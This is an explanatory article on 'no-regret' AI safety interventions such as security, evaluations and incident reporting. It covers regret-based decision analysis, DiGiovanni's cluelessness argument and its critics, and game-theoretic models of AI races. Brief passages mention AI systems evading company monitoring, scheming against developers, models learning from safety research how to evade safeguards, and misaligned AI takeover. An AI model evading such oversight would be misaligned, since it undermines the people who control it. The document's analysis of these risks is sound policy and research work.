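# Candidates for robustly positive AI safety interventions and their critics

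## What no-regret actions are and which ones are proposed for AI

In AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, a no-regret action is one that leaves the world no worse off than doing nothing would, however the technology turns out. Governments, companies and charitable funders look for such actions because informed people disagree about how fast AI will advance and which of its dangers is greatest.

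Forecasts of when AI will reach human level differ widely. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed them for the US research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power pointed to the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047, and some heads of leading AI companies expected human-level AI within one to four years. Differing definitions explain part of the gap, but people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data also reach very different conclusions.

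They also disagree about what to fear. Some worry most about misuse, such as cyberattacks or engineered viruses. Others worry about loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse. Still others worry about power concentration, in which a few people, companies or states gain lasting dominance through AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, described in 2026 how faster AI research could increase both of the last two risks, because companies' monitoring could fall behind their models' ability to evade it, and the models a company keeps for itself could become far more capable than those the public can use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the view that people and organisations will stay in control, and reach fundamentally different conclusions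 about which safeguards make sense.

Technical advice can also reverse within a few years. Caleb Watney, head of public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gives the example of training models on safety research. Two or three years ago, most people in AI safety favored this so that models would understand what humans want from them. The emerging view is that models should not train on this research, because they can learn from it how to evade the safeguards it describes. Watney concludes in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that funders should bet on moves that are "robustly good across as many timelines as possible".

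### Regret, worked through

Climate planners have long used the term. Under the definition published by Vanuatu's climate advisory board, NAB, a no-regrets option is one whose benefits, such as lower energy costs and less local pollution, at least equal its cost to society, not counting the benefit to the climate. This standard is demanding because the option must be worth taking even if climate change were no longer a problem.

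AI strategists usually apply a looser standard. They call an action no-regret if it does at least as well as inaction in every scenario considered, so the label is only as reliable as the list of scenarios. A low-regret action may do slightly worse than inaction in some scenarios. A robustly positive action is better than inaction under every reasonable way of weighing the scenarios, so the judgment does not depend on one contested estimate.

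The table below illustrates the difference with invented numbers. Each cell gives an action's payoff relative to doing nothing, followed by its regret in brackets. Regret is the payoff of the best option in that future minus the payoff of the chosen option.

| | AI stalls | AI advances steadily | AI advances very fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (1) | 0 (3) | 0 (12) | 12 |
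| Fund outside testing of AI models | +1 (0) | +2 (1) | +3 (9) | 9 |
| Tighten security at AI companies | −1 (2) | +3 (0) | +6 (6) | 6 |
| Lock AI companies down | −8 (9) | −2 (5) | +12 (0) | 9 |

Testing never has a negative payoff, so it is no-regret. Tighter security is low-regret because it loses a little if AI stalls. It is also robustly positive on any ordinary view of the odds, since its expected payoff can be negative only for someone who thinks a stall is more than 75 percent likely. The lockdown's expected payoff is more sensitive to the odds. It is +0.4 if the three futures have probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 percent, but −1.6 if ten percentage points shift from the fast future to the stall. People who disagree about the speed of AI will therefore disagree about the lockdown, and neither side is necessarily making a mistake.

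The name "no-regret" can mislead here. It compares an action with inaction, whereas regret in decision theory compares it with the best thing one could have done. Testing has a regret of 9 in the fast future, as bad as the lockdown's worst case. A planner who followed the statistician Leonard Savage's rule, which is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, would pick tighter security. (A real government could of course do several of these things at once.)

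In *Import AI 405*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, listed several "no regret" actions that would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2040, including an outside testing ecosystem, government monitoring of AI's economic effects and more investment in company security (Clark, 2025). Clark thought these would "almost certainly not" be enough if it arrived in late 2026 or 2027. Such a short timeline might call for stronger measures that people would regret if it proved wrong: security so strict that it makes work at the companies miserable, compulsory third-party testing before release, and dramatic public demonstrations of misuse. Security and testing appear on both lists, in mild and severe forms, so whether "security" is a no-regret action depends on how much of it is meant and who bears the burden.

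### The six candidates

Six kinds of action recur in these proposals. Several concern frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

- Stronger security at AI companies. The main thing to protect is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them has the model. A company that still holds the only copy can delay the release of a dangerous model until safeguards are ready, and a theft takes that choice away.
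- Technical capacity in government: a state's own staff, tools, access and legal powers for understanding and testing AI. Supporters expect officials with this capacity to notice trouble earlier and to respond with better-aimed rules.
- Evaluation infrastructure. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and the infrastructure consists of the organisations, methods and access that make such tests possible, inside companies and outside them. The hope is that people learn of a dangerous ability before the public or an attacker gets hold of it.
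- Field-building, which means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people to work on AI safety. Its intended result is more and better work on all the other items. Watney expects people, and not money, to be the binding constraint on the institutions Coefficient Giving wants to fund.
- Forecasting and monitoring of AI progress. Better forecasts and indicators would reduce the risk of surprise and tell decision-makers when a plan made for one pace of progress no longer fits.
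- Incident reporting, under which companies report accidents and near misses to a government body or the public. Others can then learn from a failure before repeating it. Watney would add an impartial investigator for AI, on the model of the US board that reconstructs the causes of plane crashes.

### How policy groups use the idea

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, that is, AI research that AI systems increasingly carry out themselves. IFP took the letter's claims one by one. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but much less evidence on how far automation would speed up AI or how dangerous that would be. Anthropic's own measurements suggested that its recent models had set a new, steeper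 trend, while the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration as of August. IFP concluded that some preparation was worthwhile anyway, and set five criteria for it. A measure should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
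4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
5. avoid setting up a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

The third criterion is the low-regret test, and its second half comes close to the strict climate version. The fourth and fifth guard against particular ways of making things worse. IFP used these criteria to select 23 recommendations. They include more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is the US government's AI testing centre; a law on incident reporting and whistleblowers; shared guidelines for protecting model weights; and tighter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. A reader who thinks competition between the United States and China is the main danger could accept all five criteria and still reject the export controls.

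Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI offer the fullest rationale in *Radical Optionality* (2026), which advises governments to avoid overregulating now while building the ability to regulate well later. Their advice rests on four assumptions. The first is that transformative AI, comparable in effect to the industrial revolution, might arrive within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to manage it. The third is that a technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight. The fourth is that the necessary institutions take years to build, which makes the advice urgent because a government that waits for certainty will be unprepared.

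The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on such capacity, provided the burden falls on taxpayers and hardly at all on innovation. In their view, even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted would repay its cost many times over if it had a 5 percent chance of helping with so large a transition. This holds as long as a failed measure only wastes money. If failure can also do harm, an average harm across the 95 percent of cases one nineteenth as large as the hoped-for benefit is enough to cancel the expected gain. Winter and Bullock tell governments to be wary of counterproductive measures, and much of the dispute over the six candidates is about how large that harm could be.

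Libertarians object that a government given new capabilities will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock concede that they cannot rule out abuse, but reply that testing, hiring and information-gathering are poorly suited to coercion, and that elected bodies can oversee them. They left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because they take the danger of power concentration seriously. Bullock (2026) adds that if rapid progress causes a surge of public demand for regulation, companies may welcome an agency able to write targeted rules. People who want strict regulation immediately object that the plan is too weak, and Bullock replies that they should still prefer it to the status quo. That reply works for the capacity-building half of the plan, but the other half, holding off on restrictive rules for now, is a bet on how much time remains and carries a large regret if AI advances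 very fast.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND separate investments that are robust across scenarios from strategies that depend on a timeline. For governments, the robust investments include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends, and forums for international coordination. The timeline-dependent strategies include aggressive near-term safety requirements and a wait-and-see approach to jobs. The usual argument for preparing early is that preparing too late could be disastrous, while preparing too soon only means having useful institutions ahead of time. Sarma and colleagues also present the counterarguments that the money has other uses, that badly designed rules favour large incumbents, and that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any level of precaution. They favour the robust investments but warn that many of them would not mature in time under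 the shortest credible timelines.

### Testing a plan against many futures

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes Robust Decision Making, a formal method that planners in other fields use to find robust actions. They start with a plan and search for futures in which it fails, whereas in conventional analysis they would predict the future and then pick the best response. The people involved first agree on goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then run a computer model of the plan under hundreds or thousands of assumptions and look for the conditions that separate success from failure. The planners revise the plan and repeat the test.

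In one application, RAND tested a Southern California water agency's 2005 plan, which did not account for climate change, against 200 futures. It counted the plan as failing in any future where the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the best estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120. The failures came from one combination of conditions: at least 10 percent less precipitation, less water seeping into the ground and a larger climate effect on imported water than expected. Keeping the same first steps but comparing supply with demand every five years, and adjusting the plan when the gap grew too wide, cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with some extra early investment, which failed in 25. Even constituents who doubted climate change could support it, because it didn't require them to agree on a forecast.

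In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) wants to apply the same thinking to AI companies' safety policies. Mengesha argues that plans that depend on an accurate forecast end either in gridlock, because the parties cannot agree on the forecast, or in overconfidence, because they agree on a wrong one. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and agencies file in advance what they would do in specified emergencies. But AI strategists cannot yet copy the whole method. The water agency had a simulation that calculated costs from rainfall, whereas no comparably trusted model estimates how much a larger testing agency would reduce the chance of catastrophe. Claims of robustness in AI therefore rest mostly on verbal reasoning about scenarios.

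### What a critic has to show

An intervention backfires when one of its effects raises the risk it was meant to lower, or raises another risk by as much or more. To be worth weighing, a backfire story needs to explain who would behave differently because of the intervention, how this would raise a risk, and why the effect would be large enough to matter. Clark gives two short examples. A public demonstration of how to misuse AI might inspire somebody to try it, and extreme security might be so burdensome that companies later abandon it.

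Critics often mix such stories with weaker complaints. Suppose a measure lowers risk by an amount *b*, has ordinary costs *c* in the same units, and raises risk by *h* through another route. One critic may claim that *b* is close to zero, for example because skilled spies will get in anyway. Another may point to *c*, such as the time researchers lose to security checks. Only someone who argues that *c* and *h* together exceed *b* is claiming that the total effect is negative. Climate science makes a similar distinction. The *Glossary* (2019) of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, defines an adverse side-effect as a harm to some other objective "without yet evaluating the net effect on overall social welfare".

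The three claims call for different replies. If a cheap measure does little, it is still low-regret, and the question is whether the money would do more elsewhere. If it has costs, someone has to compare them with the benefit. If it backfires, it is still worth taking when *h* is small. The total can be negative because the goal is bad, which is a failure of outcome robustness, or because people carry out a good goal badly, which is a failure of implementation robustness. The claims can also overlap. Compliance costs would ordinarily count under *c*, but if small companies cannot afford them and AI is left in the hands of a few large firms, the costs have raised the risk of power concentration and belong under *h*.

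## How to test whether an intervention is robustly positive

Anthony DiGiovanni's *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025) defines the two kinds of robustness, using a framework DiGiovanni credits to Anni Leskelä. An intervention is outcome-robust if moving some target variable in the intended direction, such as lowering the chance of an AI takeover, would be good on balance. It is implementation-robust if it moves that variable as intended without causing other effects that outweigh the gain.

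That leaves three ways to fail, and an apple grower could fail in all of them. The grower might keep the soil wet by watering every day, but rot the roots because wetter soil was the wrong goal. A spray against aphids might kill the ladybirds that eat them, so there are more aphids a month later than before. Or the spray might clear the aphids but also kill the bees that pollinate the blossom, so the trees produce little fruit.

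DiGiovanni suggests that outcome robustness could fail for AI safety work because a future in which misaligned AI (AI whose goals its developers did not intend) settles space may be no worse than one in which humans do. Few people in AI policy worry about this, but it is important to the argument below. The implementation failures are more familiar. Safety work might make AI companies complacent and so raise the chance of a takeover, or it might lower that chance but make a war between great powers more likely. In DiGiovanni's collection *Quotes*, the writer Wei Dai suggests that solving the safety problems company leaders can easily understand may bring forward the release of powerful AI, which leaves less time for the problems they do not notice.

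### The test, step by step

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) addresses impartial altruists, people who want to count all the consequences of an action for every being, however far away in space or time. For them, the test of whether one action is better than another is as follows.

1. List the hypotheses, which are broad descriptions of how the future might go, such as "misaligned AI takes over".
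2. Add a catch-all hypothesis for every future that nobody has thought of.
3. Divide each hypothesis into more specific versions and give each version a value, since "misaligned AI takes over" covers futures of very different worth.
4. Write down a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Each distribution is one defensible way of weighing the evidence, and gives the probability of every version under each action.
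5. Compute each action's expected value under each distribution *p*. For action A this is the sum, over all versions *h*, of *p*(*h* given A) × *V*(*h*), where *V* is the value.
6. Call A better than B only if A has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

An action is robustly positive if it beats inaction in this way. If A is better under some distributions and worse under others, the two options are incomparable. This differs from a tie because a small improvement to one of two tied options makes it better than the other, whereas incomparable options usually stay incomparable after one.

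The payoff assumed for the catch-all can determine whether an intervention counts as robustly positive. In the invented example of tighter security, the payoffs were −1 if AI stalls, +3 if it advances steadily and +6 if it advances very fast. With probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 percent, the expected value is +2.7. If the catch-all gets 10 percent and the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the expected value becomes 2.43 + 0.1*v*, where *v* is the payoff in the futures nobody has thought of. This stays positive unless *v* is below −24.3. But the set might also contain a distribution that gives a stall 70 percent and steady progress 30 percent. The expected value under that distribution is +0.2 before the catch-all is added, and giving the catch-all 10 percent makes it negative if *v* is below −1.8. Because an action has to win under every distribution, tighter security would then fail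 the test for any *v* below −1.8, even though the first distribution tolerates values down to −24.3.

### A worked case

DiGiovanni applies the test to a research programme on AI control, which develops safeguards meant to prevent serious damage even if an AI system is misaligned. The model includes four hypotheses about which kind of future becomes permanent: rogue AI settles space and imposes its values, benevolent humans do, malevolent humans do, or something else happens, such as a catastrophe that keeps anyone from Earth from settling space. The programme's total effect is the sum of the changes it makes to each future's probability, each multiplied by that future's value.

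The inputs are DiGiovanni's wild guesses, in arbitrary units of value. Two of the cases differ only in the value of the benevolent human future.

| Future | Change in probability | Value (case 1) | Contribution (case 1) | Value (case 2) | Contribution (case 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
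| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Everything else | +0.009 | 0.0 | 0.0000 | 0.0 | 0.0000 |
| Total | 0 | | **+0.0058** | | **−0.0122** |

DiGiovanni sets three of the four changes in probability. The four must sum to zero, so the change for malevolent humans is 0.020 − 0.010 − 0.009 = 0.001.

The programme achieves its aim in both cases, cutting the chance of a rogue AI future by two percentage points. It is still harmful in case 2, so it fails on outcome robustness. With the other numbers fixed, the total changes sign when the benevolent human future is worth 1.42.

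DiGiovanni allows case 2 because humans might reflect less than AI before fixing their values for good, or cooperate less. Rejecting this case on the ground that benevolent humans could not do worse than rogue AI would not guarantee a positive total. If both futures are worth 0.7, the total is still −0.0072, because only half of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to benevolent humans, and nearly all the rest goes to futures worth nothing. The 0.7 assigned to rogue AI matters more. If that future is worth zero instead, the programme is positive at every value DiGiovanni allows for benevolent humans, from 0.2 to 2.0.

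That person still has to worry about implementation. In another of DiGiovanni's pairs, the programme lowers the chance of a rogue AI future by 0.2 percentage points. If all of it goes to benevolent humans, the total is +0.0010. If only a fifth does, and the rest goes to "everything else" with a value of −0.2, the total is −0.0003, and it would stay just below zero even if the rogue AI future had a value of zero. So the sign can depend on where less than a fifth of a percentage point of probability goes, which nobody can measure.

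### Suspending judgement

DiGiovanni concludes that the programme is neither better nor worse than doing nothing and that impartial altruists should suspend judgement, and expects the same of other interventions, in AI safety and outside it. Averaging the cases into a single answer would require weights that the evidence doesn't support. Assuming that the unknown effects cancel out doesn't help either. DiGiovanni points out that people who try to improve the far future keep discovering considerations that reverse their earlier conclusions, and each discovery is some evidence about what else they have missed. The considerations people think of are also a biased sample, which depends on what they find interesting and whom they talk to. The argument applies only to reasons based on total consequences, so someone who accepts all of it can still act out of honesty and compassion.

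Under this test, a robustly positive action is not necessarily preferable to one that isn't robustly positive. Suppose there are only two reasonable distributions, P and Q, and inaction is worth 0 under both. A careful project is worth +3 under P and +1 under Q, while a bold project is worth +10 under P and −2 under Q. Only the careful project is robustly positive. But the bold project is better than the careful one under P and worse under Q, so the two are incomparable, and the test gives no reason to choose the careful one.

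An intervention can also stop being robustly positive, even if its own work doesn't change, because it displaces another project. If the careful project hires the only people who would have carried out the bold one, its value under P falls to 3 − 10 = −7, while under Q it rises to 1 + 2 = +3. Any programme that competes for scarce staff or political attention may have this problem.

### Is the test too strict?

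Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that effects on the far future should dominate large decisions about doing good. They accept that people are unaware of many relevant possibilities, but think a catch-all hypothesis can represent these without any deep change of method. They also call it "overly pessimistic" to insist that AI safety work is at least as likely to backfire as to succeed.

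In discussing imprecise probabilities, Greaves and MacAskill describe a set of beliefs that would defeat their case. Suppose someone expects 10¹⁴ future people, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 percent, and thinks that $1 billion of careful spending would remove 0.001 percent of that risk. The money would then save 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10,000 lives, or 0.001 lives per $100, which is fewer than malaria bed nets save. Greaves and MacAskill think no reasonable set of probability distributions contains this combination, though they are more confident that nobody should hold it as a single best estimate. The example only considers the size of the benefit, so it can show that the benefit is not tiny, but not that it exceeds the harm. DiGiovanni objects that they underestimate how often interventions backfire, and on that point they offer a judgement but no calculation.

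Other critics object to the rule that an action must be better under every distribution. In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good cost-effectively, ran a contest for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Will Aldred and Toby Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, reported 76 entries and a first prize for Elliott Thornley. Thornley first objects that DiGiovanni's standard is implausible, because it can let people choose an action that is not the best under any distribution. He then argues that even people who keep the standard can rank some actions. Suppose one project is worth +10 under P and −2 under Q, another is worth −2 under P and +10 under Q, and a cautious compromise is worth +3 under both. Tossing a coin between the first two has an expected value of +4 under both distributions, so it beats the compromise under both. The compromise is therefore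 a bad choice even though it is robustly positive, which should worry anyone who checks only that an intervention does no harm.

Magnus Vinding objects that a single distribution that ranks two actions differently from the rest can turn a clear preference into no preference. Vinding would instead measure degrees of preference, for example by dividing the difference between the midpoints of the two actions' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The bold project above ranges from −2 to +10 and the careful one from +1 to +3, which gives (4 − 2) ÷ (6 + 1), or about 0.29 in favor of the bold one. A result above 1 would mean that the ranges do not overlap.

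The three judges, including DiGiovanni, did not significantly change their minds. In their published comments, one objected to Thornley that an action may be best under one distribution and terrible under another, so being best under one is weak support for choosing it. One said the edges of the set are too fuzzy for Vinding's measure to yield even a degree. This objection also has some force against DiGiovanni, because if nobody can say which distributions belong in the set, it is hard to show that the set contains one under which a given intervention does harm.

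### Acting on a best guess

In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell rejects the demand to suspend judgement, arguing that a question can have a best-supported answer even if nobody can describe a procedure for finding it. For example, we can reasonably expect that starting a nuclear war would be bad, and Chappell is more confident of this than of DiGiovanni's premises combined. A commenter asked why anyone should trust Chappell over an "Anti-Richard" who has the same evidence and guesses the opposite. Chappell answered that the same question applies to trusting past experience, and that at some point people have to judge the claims on their merits.

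Chappell also borrows an argument from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose two holidays are so different that you would have no preference between them even if one came with an extra $20. Someone puts the tickets at random into two closed bags and adds $20 to one. You should take the bag with the money, although you know that you would have no preference if you could see inside. So it can be rational to prefer one option without expecting a better-informed version of yourself to agree, an expectation that DiGiovanni's argument requires. DiGiovanni replies that arguments of this kind are irrelevant to which action has the better expected consequences. The analogy is also weaker for AI safety, because the $20 is a separate benefit that nobody disputes, while the visible benefit and possible harm of a safety programme often have the same source, such as a test result that reassures people.

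Finally, Chappell proposes that actions with visible short-run value are more likely to turn out well than badly in the long run. This is plausible for saving a life but less helpful for AI safety work, since much of that work has little visible value apart from its effect on later events.

### Judging nearer goals

Another reply is to test an intervention against a narrower goal. DiGiovanni allows that people can trust their judgement where they understand the mechanisms well and have succeeded consistently in similar situations. The water planners in Southern California had an explicit account of what drove their costs, and they did not need to predict effects a million years ahead. Asking whether an intervention will reduce thefts of AI models by 2035, or deaths from AI-assisted attacks, is closer to the planners' question.

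Philosophers who defend "bracketing" make it a rule to set aside the consequences you are clueless about and decide based on the rest. The contest's other second-prize essay defended a version that starts from each affected person. The judges liked its reasoning but doubted that it would settle many choices. Even a donation for bed nets is good for some people in the far future and bad for others. Ben West (2026) suggests a less drastic alternative in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*. West treats unawareness as a lack of time to work out the implications of known facts, and argues that on this model people can estimate how much they are likely to have missed, and miss less by thinking for longer.

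The nearer question is the right one for most disputes about AI policy, because it is what governments and companies are trying to answer. It makes outcome robustness much easier to establish, since hardly anyone disputes that fewer engineered pandemics in the next thirty years would be good. Implementation robustness is still hard to establish. People who study this disagree about whether a testing agency would make companies more careful or more complacent, even in the next few years.

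### Close to even odds

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving and works at Anthropic, holds a position between the two camps. In the October 2025 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, host Rob Wiblin asked him whether a well-defined AI safety project could be 60 percent likely to do good and 40 percent likely to be neutral or harmful, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky answered, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49," referring to effects on the whole long-run future.

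Karnofsky's example was research to detect AI systems that scheme against their developers. It might draw people away from an approach that would have worked, or wrongly convince them that they had solved the problem. Measures against a takeover by AI can also make a takeover by the wrong humans easier. And in AI, unlike global health, almost any goal has some coalition working for its opposite. For effects over a few decades, Karnofsky was willing to accept about 60 to 40. Karnofsky added that bed nets would also come out close to even if judged by their effect on all future generations, so much of the doubt comes from looking so far ahead and not from AI.

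Karnofsky still thinks AI safety is probably the most important thing to work on, because even a small edge is worth having when the outcome is so large. Because of this doubt, though, he does not think it beats other causes by orders of magnitude. He also thinks doubling all the work in the field would have better odds than any single project, since independent errors partly cancel. If each of 10,000 equally important projects independently had a 51 percent chance of helping and a 49 percent chance of doing equal harm, together they would have about a 98 percent chance of doing more good than harm. But projects in one field share assumptions and side effects, so their errors are not fully independent. If safety work as a whole speeds up AI, and that is bad, doubling the work would double that harm.

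DiGiovanni would not accept the 51 percent. In *Quotes*, which reproduces parts of the interview, DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can weigh such effects precisely enough to call an intervention positive or negative without an arbitrary choice. If an honest estimate is a range from 45 to 55 percent, the formal test is inconclusive, while Karnofsky would act on a best guess. Evidence about AI doesn't resolve this disagreement, which is about how to act on very weak evidence. Both sides should still want better evidence about particular interventions, because it would narrow the range.

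### Five questions for any intervention

No one can run the formal test on a real policy, but its parts translate into questions that people can answer.

1. What is the intended effect? The answer should name the target variable, the people who would have to behave differently, and why moving the variable would be good in more than one kind of future.
2. How large is the effect, compared with what would happen anyway? A benefit close to zero cannot outweigh even a small backfire.
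3. What are the side effects? These include complacency, faster AI progress, tension between countries, and good work that doesn't happen because the intervention took its staff.
4. Who could reverse it, or turn it to another use? A funder can let a grant lapse, but nobody can recall a published method. Karnofsky doubts that giving a government new options is ever neutral, since no one knows who will hold power when it uses them.
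5. What evidence would change the verdict? *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026) warns of "hidden failure", in which a project has users, citations and funding and still makes things worse. Those are signs that people have adopted the project. Supporters and critics should each be able to name, in advance, an observation about risk itself that would count against them.

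## What models of AI races say about information on rivals

Several of the six candidates change what AI developers know about each other. Tighter security can hide a company's progress from its rivals, while outside tests, incident reports and public forecasts reveal some of it. Game theorists disagree about whether this knowledge makes a race safer. Their answers depend mostly on how much they think a small lead improves the chance of winning and whether their models allow rivals to react to what they learn.

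### A race in which the highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

- Capability, *c*, is a team's skill at building AI. Each team draws it at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Safety, *s*, is the team's own choice, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
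- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. Precautions therefore cost a team some of its chance of winning.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Enmity, *e*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds losing to another. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

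Suppose there are two teams and each knows both capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the second team needs a higher score, so it must set its own safety below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff from overtaking is then just under *s* − Δ, the chance that its AI works. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

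The leader wins anywhere in this range, so it picks the safest point, which is *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is above 1. This matches the formula in Armstrong and colleagues' paper, which omits the intermediate algebra.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The second team's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it holds back and just under 0.2 (0.4 − 0.2) if it overtakes, so it holds back. If the leader had chosen a safety of 0.6, the second team could have overtaken with a safety just under 0.4, for an expected payoff just under 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it would get by losing. The leader can choose full safety without being overtaken only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

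### Why more information can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two other cases. In one, no team knows any capability, not even its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. In the other, each team knows only its own capability, *x*, and chooses *x*/(*ne* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

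| Enmity | Maximum capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that cuts safety accepts a definite loss of safety for a small improvement in its odds of winning. With private information, the danger comes from a weak team winning, which happens only if both teams are weak. With public information, the danger comes from close races, in which even a very capable leader has to cut safety. As *μ* grows and skill matters more, the chance that both teams are weak falls as 1/*μ*², but the chance that they are close falls only as 1/*μ*. Public information is therefore the most dangerous case when skill matters a lot.

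The paper's abstract states without qualification that danger increases with what teams know about each other. The third row of the table is a counterexample, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge such cases in the body of the paper. They suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. The no-information case is also not much use to a policymaker in 2026, because AI companies already know how good their own models are. The remaining choice is between private and public information, and the model does not show which is safer in general.

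### The reward for narrowly finishing first

Under the scoring rule, the team that is ahead wins for certain, however small its lead. A 2018 post on the discussion site LessWrong, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, attributes the race to the bottom to this "cliff". When teams are almost level, a tiny cut in safety greatly increases a team's chance of winning, so it is always worth making.

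If the chance of winning rises smoothly instead, a team should move resources from safety to speed only when

(proportional fall in the chance that its AI is safe) ÷ (proportional rise in its chance of winning) < (proportional loss if the rival wins instead).

Suppose two equal teams each have a 50 percent chance of winning and an 80 percent chance of building a safe AI if they win, and each values a rival's success half as much as its own. A step that raises one team's chance of winning to 52 percent is then worth taking only if it lowers that team's chance of building a safe AI by less than about 1.5 percentage points. Some steps will meet this condition and others won't, so the teams need not cut safety as far as they can.

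Secrecy looks helpful in the 2013 model partly because a team that doesn't know its rival's score can't know whether a tiny cut in safety will put it in front. If luck already makes the winner uncertain, secrecy helps less. One commenter on the post argued that real races mostly lack a sharp cutoff between winning and losing, because nobody is sure who will win and a runner-up can still capture a lot of the value.

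### Far apart or close together

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, rebuilt the model for two states with luck included. A state's score is still capability minus safety, but a higher score only improves its odds. If the scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. At *m* = 0, each side is equally likely to win. A score lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning at *m* = 1, 77 percent at *m* = 6 and 98 percent at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the 2013 rule applies again, and Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity.

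Disclosure can raise or lower safety. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, because the laggard would gain little by cutting corners and the leader is unlikely to be overtaken. If they learn that they are close, they may cut safety drastically for a small edge.

The calming effect of disclosure is stronger when decisiveness is low or moderate, because luck then makes cutting corners not worthwhile even for evenly matched rivals. Disclosure does net harm only when decisiveness and enmity are both high and capabilities vary so widely that teams would usually have been safe under secrecy. In the main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information becomes more dangerous than private information at *m* = 6. Even then, the harm may be small. With the same enmity and maximum capability, the 2013 formulas, which describe unlimited decisiveness,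 give a 49 percent chance of disaster whether information is private or public. Raising the maximum capability to 3 changes the chance to 13 percent with private information and 27 percent with public information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. Proof of the true numbers might have prevented the rush. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate a theory, and the missile race was more about numbers than about skimping on safety. But the boast does show that a disclosure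 calms rivals only if they can check it.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published their results. By 1942 the estimates were good enough to plan around, and the United States was spending heavily on a secret programme. Confident public forecasts may contribute to such a change by persuading rivals that the path to victory is clear. A disclosure policy that calms a race early on may therefore need to change later.

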